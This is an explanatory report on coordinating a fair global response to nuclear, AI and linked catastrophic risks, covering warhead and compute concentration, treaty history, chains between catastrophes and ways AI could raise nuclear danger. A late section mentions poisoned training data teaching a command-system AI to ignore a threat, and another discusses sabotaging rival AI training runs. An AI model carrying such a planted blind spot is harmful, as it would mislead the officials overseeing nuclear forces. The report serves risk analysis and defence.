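# Coordinating a fair global response to nuclear, AI and other linked catastrophic risks

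## Who controls the dangerous technologies and who is exposed to them

A few governments and companies decide how to build and use nuclear weapons and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), but a war, an accident or misuse could harm countries that had no part in those decisions. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and companies in two of them, the United States and China, develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. Diplomats have been trying since 1946 to agree on common rules for such technologies, and have repeatedly disagreed about who may hold them and what the holders owe everyone else.

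### Catastrophe, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes severe harm to human life and welfare worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, included the loss of prospects, which covers outcomes such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits existential risk to extinction. The assessment that the Act required (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one under either definition.

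A U.S. Senate version of that bill gave examples: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. Questions of fairness differ greatly across that list because someone decides whether to launch a missile or release an AI model, while nobody decides whether a supervolcano erupts.

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* gives the UN's definitions of three more terms from disaster planning. The hazard is the damaging process or event. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and crops where the hazard strikes. Vulnerability covers the conditions that affect how much harm they suffer. In a nuclear winter, for example, soot from burning cities darkens the sky, cools the land and shortens the growing season. The cold and the dark are the hazard. Two countries with fields under the same sky have the same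 exposure. If one has a year's grain in store and the other buys its wheat month by month, the second is far more vulnerable.

### Who holds the weapons and the computing power

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used count of nuclear weapons. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and so available for use. The country figures below are from SIPRI (2026).

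| State | Usable warheads | All warheads, including retired ones |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total has fallen from 12,241 a year earlier, but the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the whole decline to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. All of these numbers are estimates, and they have become harder to make because New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

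Russia and the United States hold almost 86% of all nuclear warheads, so they would have to do most of the disarming. But countries with far smaller arsenals could also start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan, which fought a brief armed conflict in May 2025, have 360 warheads between them, about 3% of the total.

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead count. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, needs so much compute that only a handful of organisations can afford to train it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. In the same year, American institutions produced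 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

These percentages describe where the machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same split for March 2025 but cautions that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it, since companies rent capacity across borders. Press coverage tends to miss this distinction; The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) described the United States as "controlling" three-quarters of the power. The split by owner is even more lopsided. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure excludes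 smuggled chips and the foreign capacity that Chinese firms rent, so it probably understates what Chinese developers can use, though Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

Governments own the nuclear warheads, whereas private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Firms therefore make the decisions about safeguards and release, and a government that wants to change those decisions has to use law, procurement or pressure. The power to obstruct frontier AI is spread a little more widely than the power to build it. The United Nations panel reports that single suppliers hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of chip production. One is the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch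 or Taiwanese authorities could therefore hold up the whole industry without training frontier models themselves.

Technology-holding states are those that have nuclear weapons or where companies build and control the most capable AI. These two groups only partly overlap. The United States and China belong to both, while Russia has about 44% of the nuclear warheads but at most 10% of the compute.

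### Three versions of the central claim

Most demands for a fairer response rest on the claim that a few governments and companies can cause or prevent a catastrophe whose harm would spread well beyond them. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, said that many delegations had framed AI in these terms, asking who designs it and who bears the risks. By his count, reported in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022.

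People who make the claim often slide between three statements, which need different evidence:

- Harm falls on everyone.
- Harm falls equally on states with and without control.
- Harm falls more heavily on states without control.

To show that everyone is exposed to harm from a hazard, one has to identify a route by which it reaches every country, such as the atmosphere, the food trade or the internet. This exposure is enough to justify asking for a say in decisions about the hazard, but it doesn't determine who should get help first, or how much.

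Equal harm is a much stronger claim, and an odd one if taken literally, because differences in wealth, distance from the targets, food stores and competence of government would all have to cancel out. The clear case is extinction, where everybody loses everything and nobody is left to compensate. The claim appeals mostly for diplomatic reasons. If leaders in Washington and Beijing stand to lose as much as leaders in Dhaka, self-interest can provide some of the motivation to act that would otherwise have to come from a sense of justice.

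The claim that states without control of these technologies suffer heavier harm matters most in arguments about who should pay. It is also the easiest of these statements to get wrong, because "heavier" depends on how harm is measured. A country of one million people cannot lose as many lives as the United States, but it can lose a larger share of its population, or things it has no money to rebuild. The United Nations panel described the global South as "disproportionately vulnerable" to the misuse of AI because its local resilience and means of mitigation are limited. Vulnerability is different from exposure, however, and rich countries might be more exposed because they have more networked banks and power stations to attack.

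The claim that countries without these technologies suffer the heavier harm can be false. In a nuclear war, blast and fire would first strike the belligerents' own cities and bases. Months later, when harvests fail, a country that was never targeted might be worse off than some that were. So there is no single answer to who suffers most even in one catastrophe, let alone for nuclear weapons and AI together.

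### Why "without control" does not mean "poor"

States without control are those that a technology can harm but that cannot decide how others build, use or stop it. The UN panel's findings suggest that they include rich countries as well as poor ones. The panel found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier AI models or to take a meaningful part in governing them.

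Australia and Kenya both lack control over frontier AI, but their vulnerability to it is very different. Neither country trains frontier models or can order an American or Chinese company to delay a release. Australia's income per head is roughly thirty times Kenya's, so if a misused model disabled payment systems in both countries, Australia could better afford to hire specialists and cover the losses for a while. Much of Kenya's everyday commerce also runs through mobile money, and the panel singles out mobile-money scams in East African languages as a kind of misuse that existing safeguards may not suit.

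Some poorer countries also control dangerous technologies. Pakistan is poorer per head than Kenya and has about 170 nuclear warheads. India and China are also nuclear-armed. Many authors count India, and some count China, as part of the Global South, the usual collective name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. A rule under which "the North" pays "the South" would therefore send money to several nuclear-armed states and collect it from dozens of countries that have never had nuclear weapons. A proposal has to specify whether it relies on control of the technology or on wealth.

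### From the Baruch Plan to the UN's panel on AI

The first attempt at a common response would have ended the division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the raw materials. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and it refused to give up the veto. Neither side accepted the other's order, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

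In the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), governments accepted the division and attached conditions to it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The SIPRI director Karim Haggag calls this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain". It is uneven, because inspectors can check renunciation from the first day, while the disarmament clause has no deadline. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and almost every state belongs, with India, Pakistan and Israel the notable exceptions (Geo News, 2026). The parties' review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, as the 2015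 and 2022 conferences had.

Impatience with that missing deadline fed a campaign about the weapons' humanitarian effects. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear detonation does to people and whether any relief agency could cope with one. Shifting the subject away from deterrence was shrewd, because the nuclear-armed states could claim special knowledge of deterrence but not of burns, fallout and hunger. The campaign led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons and requires help for those they have harmed. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

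The UN's work on AI is much younger and requires far less of anyone. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) traces it from an advisory body in 2023 through the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which member states committed to improving the international governance of AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created two standing bodies: the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which all 193 member states can speak. The panel has 40 members, and UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and, according to Fudan University (2026), will meet again in New York in May 2027. No state has renounced anything under these arrangements, and no company has to open its models to the panel. The United States, the leading holder of the technology, does not fully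 support them. President Trump, who has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", told the General Assembly in September 2026 that people were vastly overstating them.

*AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that on 16 September, six days before that session's high-level week, Secretary-General António Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He repeated the list to the assembled leaders on 22 September, according to *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (ABC News, 2026). He was using "existential" loosely, since inequality by itself is unlikely to end humanity. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, who discussed each item on the list, treated inequality as something that makes the other two worse.

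Nuclear war is not on the list. A year earlier, *Disarmament over destruction* (Global Issues, 2025), a preview of the UN's annual disarmament meeting, had called nuclear weapons an existential threat to humanity, and Guterres had told that meeting that they "continue to menace our world" (*Secretary-General’s remarks*, 2025). In his speech of 22 September he also set out four "tests of power", and Sfrijan reported that he put war and peace first (*Antonio Guterres, discurs la ONU despre marile crize ale lumii*, 2026), so the omission does not show that he now thinks the danger has passed.

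## Tracing how one catastrophe leads to another

Guterres named AI, climate change and inequality side by side, and most official lists of catastrophic risks also present threats this way. Such lists help governments decide what to worry about, but to decide what to coordinate, governments also need to know whether and how much a change in one threat would affect another, and who could interrupt that effect.

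Hardly anyone disputes that the threats are connected. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), a survey by the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, opens with a warning against tackling climate change, the loss of species, weapons of mass destruction and military AI in "isolated silos". But almost everything in a global economy is connected, so negotiators can't do much with this warning until someone spells out how the threats affect one another.

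### Writing the chain down

Safety engineers' practice of breaking a risk into steps can help trace how one catastrophe leads to another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits each AI risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them as a flowchart. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model capable enough to help, the event is somebody releasing a pathogen, and the consequence is mass illness and death. For a pair of catastrophes, an analyst can start from something that could happen on a particular date, such as a failed monsoon, because "climate change" is too broad to be a first step. The analyst can then list each step towards the second catastrophe, along with the evidence for it and who could stop it.

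*De-siloing Existential Threats II* (Penrose, 2024) describes a network of young nuclear specialists who wanted such maps to show the people affected as well, including Indigenous communities whose land had been polluted by uranium mining and weapons tests. One of their cases shows why the note on evidence matters. They cite the hacking of Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, by groups tied to Russia and China as an incident that connects nuclear security, the environment and new technology. But their source was a newspaper investigation, and both Sellafield and the British nuclear regulator said they had no evidence that state hackers had got in.

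Most links between catastrophes are of four kinds:

- One event triggers another.
- One event makes another more damaging.
- Two events share a cause.
- One event disables the response to another.

When one catastrophe triggers another, the remedy may differ from when both have a common cause. If a drought would trigger a war, relieving the drought may prevent the war, but doing so may not help if something else is causing both.

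### A drought that sets off a war

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a global crisis occurs when a fast trigger combines with a slow stress to push a system out of equilibrium. This helps explain why the same kind of event can pass almost unnoticed in one decade and cause havoc in the next. In the paper's terms, climate change is mostly a stress, while a particular drought or flood is a trigger.

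India and Pakistan, which share the rivers of the Indus basin, are the usual example. A chain from climate to nuclear war might run like this:

1. A dry year, in a river system that warming has made less reliable, leaves Pakistani farmers short of water.
2. Pakistan's government blames Indian dams upstream, and relations deteriorate.
3. Militants attack a target in India, and India answers with air strikes.
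4. The strikes hit Pakistan's nuclear forces, or seem about to.
5. Pakistan uses a nuclear weapon before it can lose it.

Each step is plausible, which makes the story persuasive, but the whole chain is much less likely than any one step. If each of the four steps after the dry year had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chain would be completed in only one dry year out of sixteen, and the last step is generally thought to be much less likely than 50%.

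The evidence for the early steps is thin. In the Global Challenges Foundation survey, the Earth-system researchers Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström write that environmental decline is increasing the likelihood of disease, displacement and conflict, but they do not estimate by how much. Most statistical work on climate and violence concerns civil wars and local clashes, so we can learn little from it about wars between states. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan does not fit the chain very well. In April, militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India then suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the Indus waters, Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and in May the two countries fought. Water certainly raised the stakes, but the violence began with the militant attack, not a water shortage.

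There is better evidence that ordinary fighting can reach nuclear forces. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of SIPRI cites the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, which damaged over 40 strategic bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces. He argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Moscow had taken the attack for a deliberate Western attempt to cripple those forces. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon, so the fourth step does not always lead to the fifth, at least when the state attacked has thousands of other warheads to fall back on, far more than Pakistan has.

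### AI assistance and a worse pandemic

A catastrophe can also become more harmful without becoming any more likely. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has units for vulnerability, so the equation is useful for thinking about risk rather than calculating it. It shifts attention from the spectacular event to the condition of the people it hits. For example, a war that empties hospitals of staff doesn't change a virus, but the virus will then kill more people. According to the paper, reducing one hazard may barely lower the total risk, because a society that is fragile enough can reach the same end by many routes. The paper calls the slow, undramatic routes "boring apocalypses".

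AI might make the hazard itself more dangerous. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, warns that misuse of AI in biotechnology could lead to more potent and deadly pathogens. For example, a group with laboratory experience could use an AI model to help it make a virus that spreads more easily or resists existing vaccines. If the group released the virus, it could kill more people than any the group could have made without the model.

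This claim is often confused with a different one, that AI will allow people with no training to make a pathogen at all. That would make an engineered pandemic more likely, whether or not it made one worse, and it is the claim that researchers have tested in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was completing the core sequence of tasks. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group succeeded, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

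The null result is only partly reassuring. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being a slight hindrance and with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Because the participants were novices, the trial could not show whether a model helps an expert, the person in the "more damaging" chain. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there had been no credible claim of an AI model suggesting a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. A direct test is hard to imagine, because no ethics board would let experts try to make the worst virus they could.

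### One hot year, two lost food supplies

Two disasters may happen together without either causing the other, because both result from what Lawrence and colleagues call a common stress. For example, an unusually hot summer might ruin a country's wheat and also promote a bloom of toxic algae along its coast, killing the farmed fish that people would have eaten in place of bread. Stauffer and colleagues attribute the spread of harmful algal blooms partly to climate change and partly to excess nutrients in the water, so farm run-off would also contribute to the bloom.

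Shared causes can badly upset a country's planning. Suppose its wheat harvest and fish catch each fail in one year out of twenty. If the failures were independent, they would coincide once in 400 years. But suppose both happen only in hot years, which come once a decade, and each food supply then has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each still fails in one year out of twenty, but the two now fail together once in 40 years. A ministry that studied wheat and fish in separate offices would get both failure rates right and still hold far too little food in reserve.

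Lawrence and colleagues add a further pattern, feedback between systems, which a list of one-way links can easily miss. War deforests land and breaks down the institutions that manage it, which gives people who depend on that land more to fight over. Outsiders can break this loop at whichever point they can reach, largely regardless of which event came first. For example, they could restore land during a ceasefire even if land played no part in starting the war.

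### A collapse that stops solar geoengineering

In the last kind of link, one catastrophe weakens the protections against another. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a human failure to prevent or limit the damage. An asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, its dust circles the planet, and the darkness stops crops from growing for longer than people can cope. The scheme's most useful feature is that it treats the human failure as a separate part, which leads us to ask what else might cause that failure.

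Solar geoengineering is the clearest case. The idea is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, where they send some sunlight back into space and cool the surface. No government has deployed it. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the spraying has to continue, and meanwhile the carbon dioxide stays in the air and may go on building up. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double catastrophe*, consider what happens if it stops:

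1. Governments spray particles for decades, and people, farms and cities adapt to the cooler climate.
2. A pandemic or a nuclear war causes a collapse, and nobody can keep the aircraft flying.
3. The particles fall out, and temperatures climb rapidly towards where they would have been without the spraying.
4. The heat strikes survivors who are already short of food, medicine and working governments.

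The paper considers human extinction a plausible worst case. It argues that the decision to start spraying depends on whether global catastrophe is more likely from this double disaster or from climate change without any geoengineering. It also treats the scenario as a reason to cut emissions and to build communities that could feed themselves after a collapse.

How worrying this scenario is depends mainly on whether the collapse would disable every state that could take over the spraying. If only one country collapsed, another with spare aircraft and material could resume in time, because the particles linger long enough to give the survivors some months. Keeping the means of spraying in several distant places would therefore be a fairly cheap precaution, but it would also let more governments use the technology against their neighbours' wishes.

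### What a link is worth in numbers

A causal chain shows how harm could spread, but a government also needs probabilities to decide whether breaking a link is worth the effort. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a severe crisis between nuclear-armed states occurs in 10% of years. In a crisis year the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon is 3%, and in any other year it is 0.5%. The yearly risk is the average of the two, weighted by how common each sort of year is:

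(10% × 3%) + (90% × 0.5%) = 0.30% + 0.45% = 0.75%

Over 30 years, if the years are independent, the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − 0.0075)³⁰, or about 20%. Now suppose that diplomats halve the frequency of crises, to 5% of years:

(5% × 3%) + (95% × 0.5%) = 0.15% + 0.475% = 0.625%

The risk over 30 years falls to about 17%. Halving the number of crises removes only a sixth of the risk, because most of the risk in this example comes from ordinary years, which are individually safer but nine times as common. Halving the risk in ordinary years instead would lower the yearly risk to 0.525%.

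The least certain number here is the 3%, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Chance of nuclear use in a crisis year | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with half the crises | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (crises make no difference) | 0.50% | 0.50% | none |
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.525% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.75% | 0.625% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 0.975% | 33% |

In absolute terms, preventing crises is worth 19 times as much in the bottom row as in the 1% row. We can't tell from history which row is right. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a period that would contain about eight crisis years if one year in ten were a crisis year. The chance of getting through eight crisis years without nuclear use is 92% if the risk in each is 1%, and still 43% if the risk is 10%.

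Even if the figures of 3% and 0.5% are accurate, they don't show why crisis years are more dangerous. The crisis itself might create the danger, through alerts, fear and haste. Or hostile leaders might cause both the crises and the willingness to use nuclear weapons, in which case preventing a particular crisis would leave much of the danger in place.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how much climate policy could reduce nuclear risk. The policy would prevent only crises caused by climate stress. If these were a tenth of all crises, ending them would lower the yearly risk from 0.75% to 0.725%. On these numbers, preventing nuclear war isn't a major reason to cut emissions, though there are other excellent reasons to do so.

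### When to treat threats together

The case for addressing catastrophic risks together is strongest where one measure works against several of them. Avin and colleagues compared eight scenarios and noted that an asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and starve people. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of the three. Funding only disarmament, as someone considering nuclear war alone might, would leave people unprepared for an eruption, which no treaty can prevent. Stauffer and colleagues give a one-in-six chance per century of an eruption large enough to cause a volcanic winter, and add that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for one.

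Countries can also find it easier to agree on a response than on the risks that make it necessary. India and Pakistan could both join a food plan for volcanic winters without discussing their warheads. Avin and colleagues note that a measure is not a priority just because it helps against several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Liu and colleagues give the example of powerful AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic but would help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. It might also reveal the hidden missiles and submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on, giving their owners a reason to fire early. A biosecurity agency working alone would probably miss both dangers. Avoiding such conflicts seems a better reason to map the links between risks than finding shared remedies,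 because missing a conflict can create a new danger, which is worse than the money wasted by missing a shared remedy.

Negotiating linked threats jointly, however, would create a very large agenda. Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of 302 recognised hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. From 254 responses, they identified ten, including pandemics, nuclear winter, armed conflict and algal blooms. Respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the official catalogue, and the researchers added both as forces that amplify the other hazards. These twelve items make 66 pairs, each of which could be linked in several ways. No conference could negotiate 66 relationships, and a state that wanted to delay action on one threat could insist on settling another first. The decision to negotiate threats jointly is therefore separate from the decision to study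 them jointly.

The survey also shows how little has been measured. Its ranking reflects agreement among experts, not probability or severity. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could escalate, while those who judged flash floods split 38 to 39. The survey's diagram shows how its twelve items interact, but not how strongly. Critics of the word "polycrisis" have a point if it only names these interactions. The article summaries on Thomas Homer-Dixon's website acknowledge the backlash but argue that the idea can motivate urgent research into how crises interact. That is a fair argument for a research programme, but a much weaker one for a treaty.

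Stauffer and colleagues recommend that governments prioritise the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, even though the usual assessments favour frequent ones. They want central government, rather than already busy emergency agencies, to take charge of catastrophic risks, and they want help for countries with less capacity to manage risk. They also urge researchers to look for "circuit-breakers", actions that slow or halt a disaster as it grows. This approach is useful when the links between risks haven't been measured, because one can often see where to break a chain of events without knowing how likely the chain is. They give no examples, but a hotline between rival capitals would be one. Wan recommends hotlines, along with advance notice of military activities.

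In the concluding chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) call for three shifts in global governance. First, they want institutions and funders to connect separate policy fields, with more foresight and early warning. Second, they want stronger international courts and new law, including an instrument on autonomous weapons. Third, they want more influence for the Global South, including through reform of the UN Charter and the Security Council. Only the call to connect policy fields follows from the links between threats. The other two shifts may be right, but one could argue for them just as well if every threat were independent.

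Their most telling example actually favours narrow arrangements. Governments mount a coordinated international response when the chance of an asteroid impact exceeds 1%. No comparable mechanism exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, although Mineur and colleagues consider that risk far higher. The asteroid system covers a single hazard, has an agreed threshold and a small community of specialists who know whom to call, and did not require Security Council reform.

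## How AI changes the risk of nuclear war

A state runs its nuclear forces through a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, sensors, computers and links that monitor the weapons and carry an order to use them. As far as outsiders can tell, no nuclear-armed state has given AI the authority to launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. But AI could still make nuclear war more likely by misleading or rushing leaders, or by making a government doubt that its weapons would survive an attack.

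### False alarms and misplaced trust

Early-warning systems produced false alarms long before modern AI. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing.

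An AI system that sorts sensor data into "launch" and "no launch" could make the same kind of mistake. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore think tank, explain why in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Developers have little data to train such a system on, so it may do well in simulations and fail in operation. Its output can also look more objective than a colleague's opinion, so operators under pressure may be tempted to rely on it too much. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper cites no case in which AI has caused a nuclear alert.

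Better analysis could also prevent false alarms. Software trained on years of satellite images might well have recognised that sunlight caused the 1983 alarm. France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed General Assembly resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems, because they said AI could benefit those systems.

Whether more accurate nuclear warnings make people safer depends on how leaders respond to them. To use invented figures, if a system gives one false alarm a year and leaders would launch on one in 1,000, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 0.01%. But leaders have good reason to take alarms more seriously from a system that is rarely wrong. If they would now launch on one false alarm in 50, the yearly risk is 0.2%, twice the original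 risk.

### Less time to decide

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Once officers have detected the launch, assessed it and reached the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide. Mennesson and Harjani worry that the speed of AI will shorten this time further and leave too little for deliberation and diplomacy.

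AI does not change a missile's flight time, which sets the deadline for a president's decision. If software cuts an analysis from six minutes to two, the president gains four minutes. The danger is greater when AI speeds up the fighting around the decision. For example, AI-planned conventional strikes might destroy dozens of radars and command posts in an hour, and the government under attack would have little time to work out whether a nuclear strike was coming next. A government that expects to be short of time may also prepare in dangerous ways, such as keeping missiles on higher alert or letting junior commanders fire them.

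A government has much less reason to hurry if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. AI may also weaken that confidence.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles deter an attack because an enemy can't find them and so can't destroy them. AI can search far more sonar recordings, satellite images and radio signals than human analysts can, and it may detect patterns in how the submarines and trucks move. A government that thought a rival had located most of its weapons would have a reason to disperse them, build more, or fire before losing them.

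Disarming a large nuclear power would remain extremely hard. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95% chance of locating each of 100 mobile launchers. The chance of locating all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average five launchers escape detection. The attacker must then hit the other 95 before they move. The defender can add decoys, hide launchers in tunnels, and keep its submarines close to home, where its navy can protect them.

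Small forces are more vulnerable. Britain normally has just one armed missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy with a 95% chance of finding it would have the same chance of finding Britain's whole force at sea. The chances of finding each submarine also may not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection might expose all of them together.

No navy has publicly demonstrated such a breakthrough, though a navy that had one would keep it secret. Because of that secrecy, a government can't confirm that its submarines are still hidden, and it might act on a mistaken fear that they have been found. This danger is probably most serious for North Korea and Pakistan, which have small arsenals and much stronger adversaries.

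### Intrusion into command systems

An intruder in a nuclear command network could hide a real attack, fake one, or block an order. AI can help intruders by finding flaws in software faster than people can. Any AI inside the network would also be a new target. Mennesson and Harjani give the example of poisoned training data, which could teach a system to ignore a particular threat and might go unnoticed until a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), from a project sponsored by the US State Department, concludes that governments would benefit from working with private developers on such weaknesses.

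In the Global Challenges Foundation survey, Wilfred Wan of SIPRI describes the February 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which disrupted internet access across Ukraine on the eve of the full-scale invasion. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Moscow. The network had no nuclear role, but some military satellites carry messages for both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on one of those could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike, even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt a conventional campaign.

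Isolation, backups and sometimes old technology give nuclear command systems some protection against intruders. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one such system until 2019. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before an intruder does, so it's hard to tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Fabricated information in a crisis

A convincing AI-generated fake could make a government believe that a rival had made a threat or already attacked. In December 2016, before AI could produce good fakes, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

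AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce and more persuasive. Wan reports a wave of AI-generated content during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and quotes researchers who say that disinformation campaigns aim to push both governments into more belligerent positions. Public anger may matter more than deceived generals, because a prime minister who knows a video is fake still has to deal with millions of voters who believe it.

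The fakes of 2025 did not prevent a ceasefire after four days, and there is no public evidence that either government ordered a strike because of a fake. Leaders can also use radar, agents and phone calls to verify what they see, so a fake is most dangerous when it confirms what they already fear and they have no time to check it.

### Fear of a decisive lead, and threats of sabotage

AI could also lead to nuclear war by making a government fear what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. If one state seemed close to building a system that could break its rival's codes and locate all its submarines, the rival might decide to act while its deterrent still worked.

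Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, tried to turn this fear into a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power deters the others from trying to gain dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, and recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

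Mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, works differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, while a saboteur has to act before the harm occurs, based on an estimate of how close a secret project is to a threshold that nobody has defined. Sabotage may also gain only a little time, since a company can restore a damaged training run from a backup and spread its work over several sites. If cyberattacks stopped working, the saboteur would have to give up or bomb a nuclear-armed state.

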